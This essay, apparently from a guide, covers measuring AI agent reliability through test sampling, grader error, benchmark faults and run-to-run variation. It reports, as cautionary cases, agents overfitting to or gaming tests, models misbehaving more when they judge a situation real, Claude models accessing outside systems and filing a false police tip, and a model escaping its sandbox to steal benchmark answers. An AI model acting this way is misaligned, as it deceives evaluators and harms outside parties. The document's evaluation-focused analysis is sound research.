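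Real logs can give a rough idea of how much is missing from them. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 1,000 logged conversations include 12 types that occur only once, about 1.2% of future requests will be of types not in the log, as long as customers keep behaving the same way. The same calculation on simulated conversations would estimate only how often the simulator will produce something new.

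Personas can show that an agent fails with customers who change their minds halfway. They can also supply test runs for a type of customer whose share of real use the team already knows from logs.

### Agents that passed the examples and failed the rest

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) showed how far performance can fall outside the cases that a developer works with. It gave coding agents the task of building another agent, a job that companies increasingly delegate to them. In ten of the 25 tasks, the coding agent started from scratch with a written requirement, for example for an agent that translates scientific PDFs, and two example cases. It could submit its work up to ten times within eight hours, and each time it got back scores and comments on the examples.

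The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six cases that its builder had never seen. These tested parts of the requirement that the examples left out. One of the PDF examples was a four-page document, with one scanned page, to be translated into Chinese. An unseen case was a two-column paper to be translated into Japanese, with a paragraph split across two pages. Automatic checks gave zero to any run that failed to start, took longer than ten minutes or produced no readable output. A language model graded the rest from 0 to 100.

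Five coding agents each attempted the ten tasks, producing 50 finished agents. Eleven of these scored at least 90 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. In the crudest instance, the coding agent wrote a 2,073-line database-analysis script that never called a language model. The script searched each request for phrases from the two examples and ran queries written for them. Its score on the examples rose from 38 to a peak of 99. All six of its runs on the unseen cases failed, five of them within a hundredth of a second.

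A large part of the fall in scores came from agents that did not work at all. Wang and colleagues traced 270 unseen runs, from nine of the ten tasks. Of these, 157 (58.1%) failed the automatic checks and scored zero: 139 stopped with an error, 15 ran out of time and 3 failed in other ways. This share covers all the finished agents, including those that did poorly on the examples, so it does not show how much of the eleven agents' fall was due to crashes. Crashes are not the whole explanation, because the published scores imply an average of about 27 out of 100 for the 113 runs that passed the checks.

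The gap did not close when the researchers had another model build all ten agents again, with 25 minutes for each case instead of ten. The new agents averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the unseen cases, and a third of the runs on unseen cases still gave no valid result.

The 9.9 is an average of partial marks, not the percentage of cases in which the agents succeeded. The unseen cases were chosen to span the requirement rather than to match how often users would ask for each thing, so they test coverage in the sense above. Each builder made only one attempt per task, and scores varied widely when the researchers repeated some builds. One builder got 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on the same task. The grader was also the same model as one of the builders. None of this comes close to explaining a fall from above 90 to below 10.

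An agent's gains can shrink on unseen cases even when those cases are of the same kind as the examples. In five other tasks, the coding agent had to improve a working agent on an existing benchmark, and the researchers drew the examples and the unseen cases from the same pool. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the examples and 1.8 on the unseen cases. Some of the difference came from fitting the agent to the examples, and some came from picking the highest-scoring of several versions on 10 to 50 cases, since the top score is partly due to luck.

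A team that improves its refund agent against logged conversations risks overfitting to them, even if it sampled them perfectly. The team needs a second set, drawn in the same way, that nobody uses for improvements. Each time the team changes the agent in response to results on this set, the set becomes a less reliable test, so the team also needs a supply of fresh cases.

### What to test again after a change

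A test result applies to one version of the agent and one period of use. Every change to the agent or its use makes the result less reliable, though some changes matter much less than others.

A new model can change the success rate on any type of request, so the old results are little evidence of how the agent will perform with it. Editing the prompt is nearly as disruptive, because the agent reads its prompt in every run and nobody can work out from the text which types of request a new sentence will affect. In an example from *AgentSWE*, a DeepSeek model that was improving an office agent added written playbooks, which the agent selected by keyword. The average on the examples rose from 72.8 to 76.5, but the score for summarising a meeting fell from 97 to 0 and the score for a spreadsheet task fell from 99 to 5. A team that checked only that average would have released the new version,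 even though it scored 40.6 on the unseen cases, against 55.8 for the version it was meant to improve.

Changes to tools and other ordinary code have narrower effects, but they can break things that used to work. In ten of Wang and colleagues' tasks, coding agents added features to existing agent products. They delivered 33 modified products, 14 of which allowed an action they should have blocked. One such action was repeating an operation that must happen only once, which in a refund tool would mean paying the customer twice.

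If only the customers change, the operator may not need to rerun any tests. Suppose that routine requests fall from 70% to 60% of the total. The agent that succeeds on 98% of routine requests and 60% of hard ones now succeeds on 82.8% of all requests instead of 86.6%, which its operator can calculate from the old results. Each percentage point of requests that moves from routine to hard lowers the overall success rate by 0.38 points. The operator does need to notice the change. By reading and sorting 400 random conversations a month, the operator can estimate the share of hard requests to within about 4.5 percentage points, and therefore the overall success rate to within about 1.7 points.

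| What changed | What earlier results still support | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Very little | The whole suite, with the old and new versions on the same cases |
| Prompt or memory | Very little | The whole suite, comparing each type as well as the average |
| A tool | Results for requests that never use it, for the most part | Every type that uses the tool, and a random sample of the others |
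| Store policy | Results for requests that the rule does not touch, unless the policy is part of the prompt | The affected types, after correcting the expected answers; everything, if the prompt changed |
| The mix of requests | The success rate for each type | Nothing, only new weights |
| New types of request | Results for the old types | New cases for the new types |

The old version belongs in the comparison because a change in the test can look like a change in the agent. If the supplier updates the model that plays the customers in the same week, both versions' scores will shift together, and the team will know to check the test. El Filali and Bedar note that in this kind of testing the score matters less than whether it drops. That holds for deciding which version to release, but to renew the refund claim, the shop needs the absolute rate again.

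Some changes happen without anyone in the shop deciding on them. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, or a courier may change the format of its tracking messages. Running a small fixed set of cases every day will catch the larger effects, but 50 cases are too few to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%.

### When the agent can tell that it is in a test

A test can match October's requests exactly and still differ from real use in ways the agent detects. The shop's database may hold only 500 customers, or every conversation may involve a neat dilemma. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. It affects the measurement only if it changes the model's behavior.

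There is evidence that a model can behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* describes experiments in which models working as agents took harmful actions, such as leaking sensitive information to competitors. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude to assess whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. It misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test.

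In this comparison, nobody assigned Claude's beliefs at random, so whatever led it to call one situation real may also have made misbehaviour more likely there. The researchers had also seen no such misbehaviour in actual deployments. The finding still undermines the usual assumption that an agent fails as often in real use as it does in tests.

An agent's belief about whether it is being tested acts as a hidden type of input in the operational profile, and the test may give it the wrong weight. For example, an agent might break a payment rule in 1 in 1,000 conversations when it suspects a test and in 1 in 100 when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of the test runs and never in the shop, the test will show about 1.9 violations per 1,000 conversations, even with more runs, while the rate in the shop will be 10 per 1,000.

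Reweighting, which worked in the earlier example, only partly solves the problem here. A researcher can read what the model wrote before acting and compare the failure rate in runs where it mentioned a test with the rate in runs where it didn't. But a model may detect signs of a test without mentioning them, and what it writes may not be what determined its action. A better check is to make the test more realistic in steps and measure the failure rate at each one. If the rate rises with realism, the rate in real use is probably higher still.

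How much test awareness matters depends on the claim. A refund agent that adds two prices wrongly will most likely do so whether or not it suspects a test. Awareness is a bigger problem for claims about what an agent would choose to do, such as whether it would break a rule to finish a task. The refund claim involves both ability and choice, since an agent may pay out money that the policy forbids through confusion or by working around the policy.

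### Tests made from real traffic

One response to these problems is to test agents on real conversations instead of invented ones. Real conversations have users' own wording, include each kind of request as often as it occurs in real use, and contain less that an agent could recognise as artificial.

In the simplest method, the team gives the new version of the agent a logged conversation, cut off just before the old version acted, and grades the next step it writes. Every message the agent reads is real. But this method tests only single steps, and a refund may take ten. Once the new version chooses a different action from the old one, the team has no record of what the customer or the database would have done next and has to simulate the rest. If a simulated tool returns implausible results, the agent may then recognize that it is being tested.

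A team can also run a new version in parallel with the live agent. The new version receives real requests as they arrive but cannot issue refunds or send messages, and reviewers compare what it proposes with what happened. Unlike a stored set, this test keeps up with changes in the mix of requests. Like a stored log, it cannot show how customers would respond to the new version, because they are still replying to the live agent.

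Real traffic is clearly the best remedy for the problem of weights. The argument that it also helps with evaluation awareness is plausible, but depends on how much of the run remains real after the first step. Real traffic does not protect against fitting an agent to its own test, as the five benchmark tasks in *AgentSWE* showed.

### When the builders are wrong about their own test

In the cases discussed so far, the people running the test at least knew what it consisted of. Several incidents in 2026 showed that testers don't always know this, even at a company that tests models every day.

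Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The evaluations therefore recorded what the models do on the real internet when told they are in a simulation, although the builders believed they were measuring behaviour in a sealed exercise. Neither the test nor ordinary use was meant to include this situation.

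Anthropic needed several attempts to find the affected runs. It first searched about 141,000 records of runs that it thought might have had internet access and found three incidents. That search missed a fourth incident, which was in a set of runs that turned out to have had access too. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

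The search recognised all four known cases. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a method that recognised such incidents half the time would still recognise all four about one time in sixteen.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month later, reports cases that the company considers much less severe. In these, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved websites of American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal effects.

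The best-known case shows how a mismatch can begin with the design of a task. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and on 18 July the model used the site's real form to submit a fictional tip saying that it might have information. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Fortune also describes a case in which the model submitted forms on a government site when it should have stopped before submitting them.

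Such cases mean that anyone measuring reliability needs to check that a test environment matches its description. Before each batch of runs, a program can try to reach an outside address and confirm that the attempt fails. Afterwards, the team can compare the network log and the final state of every system with what the task should have touched. These checks also find ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of the company's recent internal evaluations. The review found no model that had broken out of the company's own *sandbox*, the walled-off environment for such tests, but it found various configuration errors that models had made use of. When a model makes use of such an error, its score may reflect the error more than the model's ability.

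*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders and makes the tests easier to repeat, because stored web pages don't change. But it also makes the tests less like real use, where agents encounter live websites with working forms. A team that tests on copies of websites therefore has to check separately whether its agent behaves the same way on the originals.

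## Deciding what counts as success

Suppose the shop has 1,000 recorded runs of version 4.2 on a test that matches October's requests. It can't calculate a failure rate until a grader sorts those runs into successes and failures, and every sorting error affects the rate. The refund claim is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests leads to a misdirected payment. A grader that wrongly fails 1 run in 100 would report about 10 failures in 1,000 runs, ten times the claim's limit, even if the agent made no mistakes.

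### What each kind of grader misses

When a task changes records, a program can check the resulting state, as τ-bench does with the shop's database. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of 224 tasks in workplace software, compares the state before and after each run. This can also reveal side effects, such as a deleted file that nobody asked the agent to touch.

A state check misses any action that doesn't change the state, such as looking up another customer's address or misdescribing the returns policy. It also needs a complete list of acceptable end states. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline task in which the customer could correctly be given either no checked bags or three free ones, but the answer key accepted only the first.

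Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow anyone to change. The correct final state is then the same as the initial one, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that only returned empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

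Programs that search an agent's messages for the right answer also have weaknesses. A search for "refundable" will match "not refundable", and an agent that lists every possible answer will pass because the list includes the right one. In the Mei Davis task, the grader looks for "54.04" and "41.64" anywhere in the messages, so an agent that swapped the two savings would still pass that check.

The usual grader for code is a set of unit tests, which run parts of the program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with expected ones. They miss faults that appear only on other inputs. Generating inputs at random helps only if those inputs can reveal a fault. For example, one common function in machine learning turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If every random input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass. Zhu and colleagues found that weak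 random testing led KernelBench, a benchmark for code that runs on graphics chips, to overstate agents' success by 31 percentage points.

Human experts can judge what no program can, such as medical necessity, but they are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. An LLM judge can read a whole trajectory against a written policy for far less money, which is why many teams with deployed agents use one alongside human review. However, LLM judges pass some failed runs and fail some successful ones, and the agent's text can influence them. Zhu and colleagues therefore want benchmark makers to show that their judge resists manipulation.

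### The right result by a forbidden route

Suppose a customer asks to return a bottle and the refund agent pays her without checking who she is. She is the real buyer, so the database ends in the right state and a grader that checks only the outcome records a success, even though the agent would have paid a thief in the same way. Grading the trajectory, meaning the steps the agent took, catches the fault in a run where it did no damage, which is useful when damaging cases are rare.

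Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such a run a "corrupt success" and counted how often it happened on τ-bench. They tested agents built on GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3, with four runs per task. GPT-5 also served as the judge. It received the policy, the expected answer and the full transcript, and checked each run on six points:

- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
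- whether its statements about the policy were true
- whether it had really done what it told the customer it had done
- whether the prices, dates and other data it reported matched what the tools returned
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered her questions

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one of the six checks, depending on the model and the domain. Judged on outcomes alone, Mistral's agent had a higher success rate in the online shop than Kimi's, 68% to 61%. When a success also had to pass all six checks, Mistral's rate fell to 16% and Kimi's to 27%. The same requirement reduced the share of shop tasks on which GPT-5, the best of the three, succeeded in all four runs from 58% to 24%.

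Many of the violations in these figures were false statements rather than break-ins to accounts. In the airline tasks, almost half of the violations by Kimi's agent were incorrect descriptions of the policy. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts a trivial slip the same as a serious one, and all three models date from 2025. The reversal in the ranking matters more than the exact percentages, because a buyer who compared the two agents on outcomes would have chosen the one that broke more rules.

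For the refund claim, the shop would separate the six points by severity, counting an unauthorised payment towards the strict limit and a misquoted rule towards the looser one. Rabanser and colleagues similarly had a model check full τ-bench transcripts against four rules and grade the severity of each violation. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

A trajectory grader should check for required and forbidden actions and otherwise let the agent choose its route. An ordinary program can enforce many such rules, for example by searching the log for an identity check before every refund. For rules that need a human reader, reading only the steps that change something would save time, since Cuadron and colleagues found that these make up 14–18% of all steps. They also found that each additional discrepancy in the number of these steps, compared with a correct run, reduced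 the odds of success by up to 96%. This is partly because τ-bench defines success by the final state of the database, which only these steps can alter. A reviewer who read only these steps would miss violations that change nothing, such as showing one customer's address to another.

### The database that stopped storing data

A grader can also apply its criteria perfectly and still pass useless work if the criteria leave out something everybody took for granted. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells an example that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave at an industry conference in 2026. A coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The new version ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored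 any data.

The test program used a predictable rule to generate its values from a starting number. The agent's version stored only that number and recalculated each value when the test requested it. A real user who saved her address would have got back a value generated by the rule instead of the address.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal, Stoica and colleagues, 2026), a paper on why accepted software fails, analyses the case using two gaps. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had written that the store must keep the values it receives, and the researchers admit that they wouldn't have thought to. The *model gap* is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in the real world. ("Model" here means a picture of the environment, not a language model.) The test assumed predictable values,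 but real users' data is not predictable.

Both the test and the written requirements needed fixing. Unpredictable test values would have exposed this trick, but the requirements would still not have mentioned storage, so an agent could, for instance, have kept the values in temporary memory and lost them in the first crash. If the requirements had mentioned storage but the test values had stayed predictable, the test could not have detected an agent that ignored the requirement.

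Krentsel and colleagues also describe an *evaluation gap*, in which the tests fail to enforce a requirement that somebody wrote down, under conditions the testers foresaw. All three gaps can occur in the refund agent's test. There is a requirement gap if the policy doesn't cover a customer claiming twice for the same bottle. There is a model gap if some real customers share a name but none of the 500 invented ones do. There is an evaluation gap if the grader looks for "54.04" without checking what the number refers to.

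A formal proof can in principle close the evaluation gap, but Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the other two gaps are closed. People often recognise bad behaviour without being able to state the rule it breaks, and they learn what they want by watching the system work. For example, an agent might issue its first four-figure refund before a manager realises that large payments need approval. For the model gap, reasoning within a description of the world can't show that the description is complete. The exceptions are small, closed problems. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible input pairs, and one line states the correct output for all of them, though it doesn't cover the circuit's speed or power use.

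Even with an incomplete rulebook, the refund manager can estimate how often the agent does something the manager would reject. The manager reads a random sample of conversations and marks each one as acceptable or not, including those that break no written rule.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect, because reviewers working from the same incomplete requirements tend to miss the same things. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes hiding the tests from the agent that writes the software, which makes it harder for the agent to fit the program to them. It leaves the requirement gap to human approval and the model gap to feedback from live use. Unwritten requirements are also a reason to test again when the model changes. According to *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), language models met requirements missing from their prompts 41.1% of the time, and a new version could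 do more than 20% worse on such a requirement than the previous version.

### Faults in well-known benchmarks

Cuadron and colleagues checked every task in both parts of τ-bench by hand. Rabanser and colleagues report that 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors, and Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a results page for the benchmark, gives the same number. The errors include wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous instructions. In one task, the airline's policy allowed compensation for a delay only after the customer changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wanted to do neither, but the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. In other tasks, a customer with two credit cards asks to pay with "the credit card", and the benchmark accepts only one of them.

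Cuadron and colleagues estimated that such faults limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. When they corrected the answers and filled in the instructions, GPT-5's airline score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, while Qwen3's rose only from 49.3% to 58.5%. Clearer instructions make a task easier as well as fairer, so fixing grading errors does not explain the whole increase. But GPT-5 handled well-specified requests better than Qwen3, and the original benchmark had ranked them in the opposite order.

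Zhu and colleagues turned lessons of this kind into a checklist. It covers whether an agent can pass a task only by having the ability being tested, whether the grading matches actual success, and whether the benchmark's makers report its limits. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had faults in their tasks, seven in their grading, and all ten in their reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. A team can look for the worst of these problems in an afternoon by running its suite on an agent that does nothing, which should score about zero, and on known correct solutions, which should score 100%.

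The most prominent benchmark undermined by faulty tests was SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% the tests required details that the problem didn't mention, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out.

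OpenAI selected these problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, and there may be more among those OpenAI did not audit. All 82 had passed the original review, which shows how much careful human reviewers can miss.

The other reason was *contamination*, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions in training. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. One of these required a setting that the description didn't mention, and in its written reasoning GPT-5.2 recalled the setting's name from the software's later release notes.

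OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation within five months, on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and by OpenAI's estimate at least ten points of that 80.3% came from broken tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

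Auditors agree that SWE-Bench Pro has many faults but differ on which are most common. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that the most common fault was tests that barely checked the required feature. OpenAI's engineers named this as the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, found wrong verdicts in about a third of the runs it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. The type of fault matters because scores will be too low if strict tests reject good work and too high if lenient tests pass failures.

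An agent can also steal the answers. Krentsel and colleagues report that an OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. It reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the benchmark's solutions. A grader that only compared answers would have marked the stolen ones correct. To guard against such shortcuts, *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which follows the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, uses one agent to score the finished work on data that the tested agent cannot reach and another to read every trajectory for signs of cheating.

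### Asking whether a maintainer would accept the work

Even sound tests leave out much of what an employer wants from a programmer. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the agents' solutions that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. METR therefore treats the result as a warning against reading benchmark scores literally, not as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

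Some newer benchmarks judge a change by whether a project's maintainer would merge it, that is, add it to the project. The coding-agent company Cognition launched one of these, FrontierCode, in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first benchmark to measure whether maintainers would merge a change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a later version combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers, which cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, tidiness and the project's conventions.

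Having maintainers write the grading criteria narrows the requirement gap, because they can include expectations that the tests don't check. It also makes the score depend partly on their tastes, and graders still have to apply criteria such as tidiness consistently. A shop could do the same by asking its refund manager to list what she looks for in a conversation, then grading conversations against that list.

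### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

If a team knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the failure rate. The *detection rate* is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of successes that it wrongly flags. The flags come from both sources:

observed rate = detection rate × true failure rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true failure rate)

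Solving for the true failure rate gives

true failure rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

If a judge detects 80% of failures and wrongly fails 2% of successes, and it flags 5% of runs, the true failure rate is about (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 3.8%. In 1,000 runs, its 50 flags would consist of about 31 real failures and 19 false alarms, and it would miss about 8 failures. If it flags only 2% of runs, the formula gives zero. A perfect agent would produce just as many flags, so the judge can't distinguish the agent's failure rate from zero. Once the true rate exceeds about 9%, the judge misses more failures than it raises false alarms, so its flag rate understates the true rate.

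The calculation assumes the judge's two error rates are known, but a team has to estimate them from runs that people have graded. Suppose the 2% false-alarm rate comes from 200 runs that people graded as successes, four of which the judge flagged. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.5% to 5%. With 5% of runs flagged, the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 5.6%, before allowing for uncertainty in the detection rate. With 2,000 graded successes and 40 flags, the range for the true failure rate narrows to between 3.0% and 4.5%.

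Such a judge is almost useless by itself for testing the strict half of the refund claim. An agent that misdirected exactly 1 payment in 1,000 would raise the share of flagged runs from 2% to 2.078%. The shop would need about 200,000 judged runs to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if it knew the false-alarm rate exactly.

The shop can remove the false alarms by having a person read every flagged run. In the example of 1,000 runs, that means reading 50 transcripts. The shop then divides the 31 confirmed failures by the detection rate to estimate the total. The detection rate is harder to measure, because only about 8 failures remain among the 950 runs that the judge passed, and a random sample of 100 of those would contain fewer than one on average. The shop can instead give the judge 100 known failures, taken from past incidents or made by altering good transcripts. If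 the judge catches 80, the detection rate is probably between 71% and 87%, which puts the failure rate in the original 1,000 runs between about 3.6% and 4.4%. Altered transcripts may be easier to catch than natural failures, in which case the true failure rate is higher.

The correction also assumes that the judge errs as often on new runs as it did on the graded ones. A judge may catch most wrong totals but miss most unauthorised payments, so each type of failure needs its own detection rate. If developers use the judge's verdicts to improve the agent by trial and error, its remaining failures may be the ones the judge misses.

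### How well LLM judges agree with experts

Reports on LLM judges often give a single figure for how often the judge and a human expert agree. Jarmak shows that a high figure can mean little. In 100 runs, the expert and the judge both pass 85 and both fail 5. The judge alone fails another five, and the expert alone fails the last five. They agree on 90% of the runs, but the judge catches only five of the ten runs that the expert failed. A judge that passed everything would also agree with this expert 90% of the time. The problem is easier to see with *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Two graders who each pass 90% of runs at random would agree on 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

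The study of corrupt successes includes one of the few checks of an LLM judge on full agent trajectories. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed 150 randomly chosen findings by the GPT-5 judge and confirmed 134 (89.3%). They also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had classed as corrupt successes and agreed with it on 94–95%, depending on the agent's model. When the judge reported a harmful or forbidden action, they used a program to compare the agent's actions with those the task required, and this confirmed 155 of 171 reports. Some of the judge's mistakes were about wording, such as treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims.

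These figures all measure *precision*, the share of the judge's reported violations that are real. They don't measure how many violations the judge missed, because nobody checked the runs it approved. The correction formula requires the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and neither can be calculated from precision alone. For GPT-5's own airline runs, removing the incorrectly reported violations lowers the share of corrupt successes from 27% to 25%, but adding the missed ones would raise it by an unknown amount.

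OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro suggests what AI reviewers may overlook, although they reviewed test tasks rather than agents' runs. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final decision, classed 200 tasks as broken, while the engineers classed 249 as broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass, which the agents' review identified as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. If LLM judges also tend to overlook what is missing, they will be worst at catching agents that skip a step.

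That is thin evidence for such a widely used method. Rabanser and colleagues list their own reliance on an LLM judge as a limitation. Models newer than GPT-5 may well judge better, but Zhu and colleagues note that the accuracy of such judges varies by field, so a shop can't rely on a published figure and has to compare the judge with its own experts on its own conversations. The experts should first grade some of the same runs without consulting each other. If two refund managers disagree on one run in ten, the policy is probably unclear, and rewriting it will improve the measurement more than a better judge would.

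## Measuring variation between runs and under small changes

Even a perfect grader shows only how one run went. Version 4.2 of the refund agent may handle Mei Davis's return correctly on Monday, then issue the refund without waiting for her to confirm on Tuesday, given the same words and the same database. A team can find out how often this happens only by running the same task several times. The team also needs to know whether the agent still succeeds when a customer words the request differently or a tool returns an error.

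### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and repeated attempts are independent. Three measures describe its performance on that task:

- pass@1 = p (a single attempt succeeds)
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k (at least one of k attempts succeeds)
- pass^k = p^k (all k attempts succeed)

Researchers were already using pass@k for models that write code when Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024. Pass^k measures whether an agent can repeat its successes. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks.

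Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 43%. Another agent that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^8 of 90%. A team therefore has to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging, since raising the overall 90% to the eighth power would give 43% for both agents.

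pass^k measures the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, not the chance that it serves k different customers in a row without a failure. If eight customers bring different requests, drawn at random, either agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each request and a 43% chance of succeeding at all eight. The two agents differ when they repeat the same task, such as compiling a sales report every night.

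Nobody knows p, so the team estimates these measures from N runs of a task, c of which succeed. The standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 8 successes in 10 runs, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is about 47%. The estimate of pass@k works the same way and subtracts from 1 the share of groups that contain only failures. It is tempting to calculate 0.8^3 instead, which gives 51%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this shortcut is too high on average, because it amounts to counting the same successful run more than once.

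Which measure matters depends on whether failed attempts are harmless. A programmer whose tests reliably recognise a correct solution can let an agent try five times and keep the one that works, so pass@5 describes what she gets. A refund agent that pays the wrong person can't undo the payment by trying again, so pass^5, the share of tasks solved on all five tries, is more relevant. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long chains of dependent calls to other software, ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks. Their pass@5 scores all lay between 85.4% and 92.3%, but their pass^5 scores ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%, so pass@5 hid large differences in how consistently the models succeeded.

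Comparing the measures can also show what kind of improvement a developer has made. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. Its average success rate rose by 3.9 to 14.5 percentage points across all five business areas, but its overall pass@5 and pass@20 did not change significantly. The training seems mostly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

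### The same benchmark, ten times

Most published scores come from running each task once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much such scores vary, using three coding models, each in two scaffolds and at two settings. Each of the twelve combinations was run ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which produced 60,000 trajectories. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who ran the benchmark once could have reported any of those ten scores.

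The two settings concerned *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each *token*, the short piece of text a model produces at each step. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most probable token, so ten runs should be identical. But the scores still had a standard deviation of between 1.0 and 1.8 points, which was never smaller than at the model's usual temperature. The causes are again rounding and server load. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses, and every later token depends on that choice.

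Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For one agent, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 at the usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. In one task, an agent had to change how Django, a web framework, steps through pages of results. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

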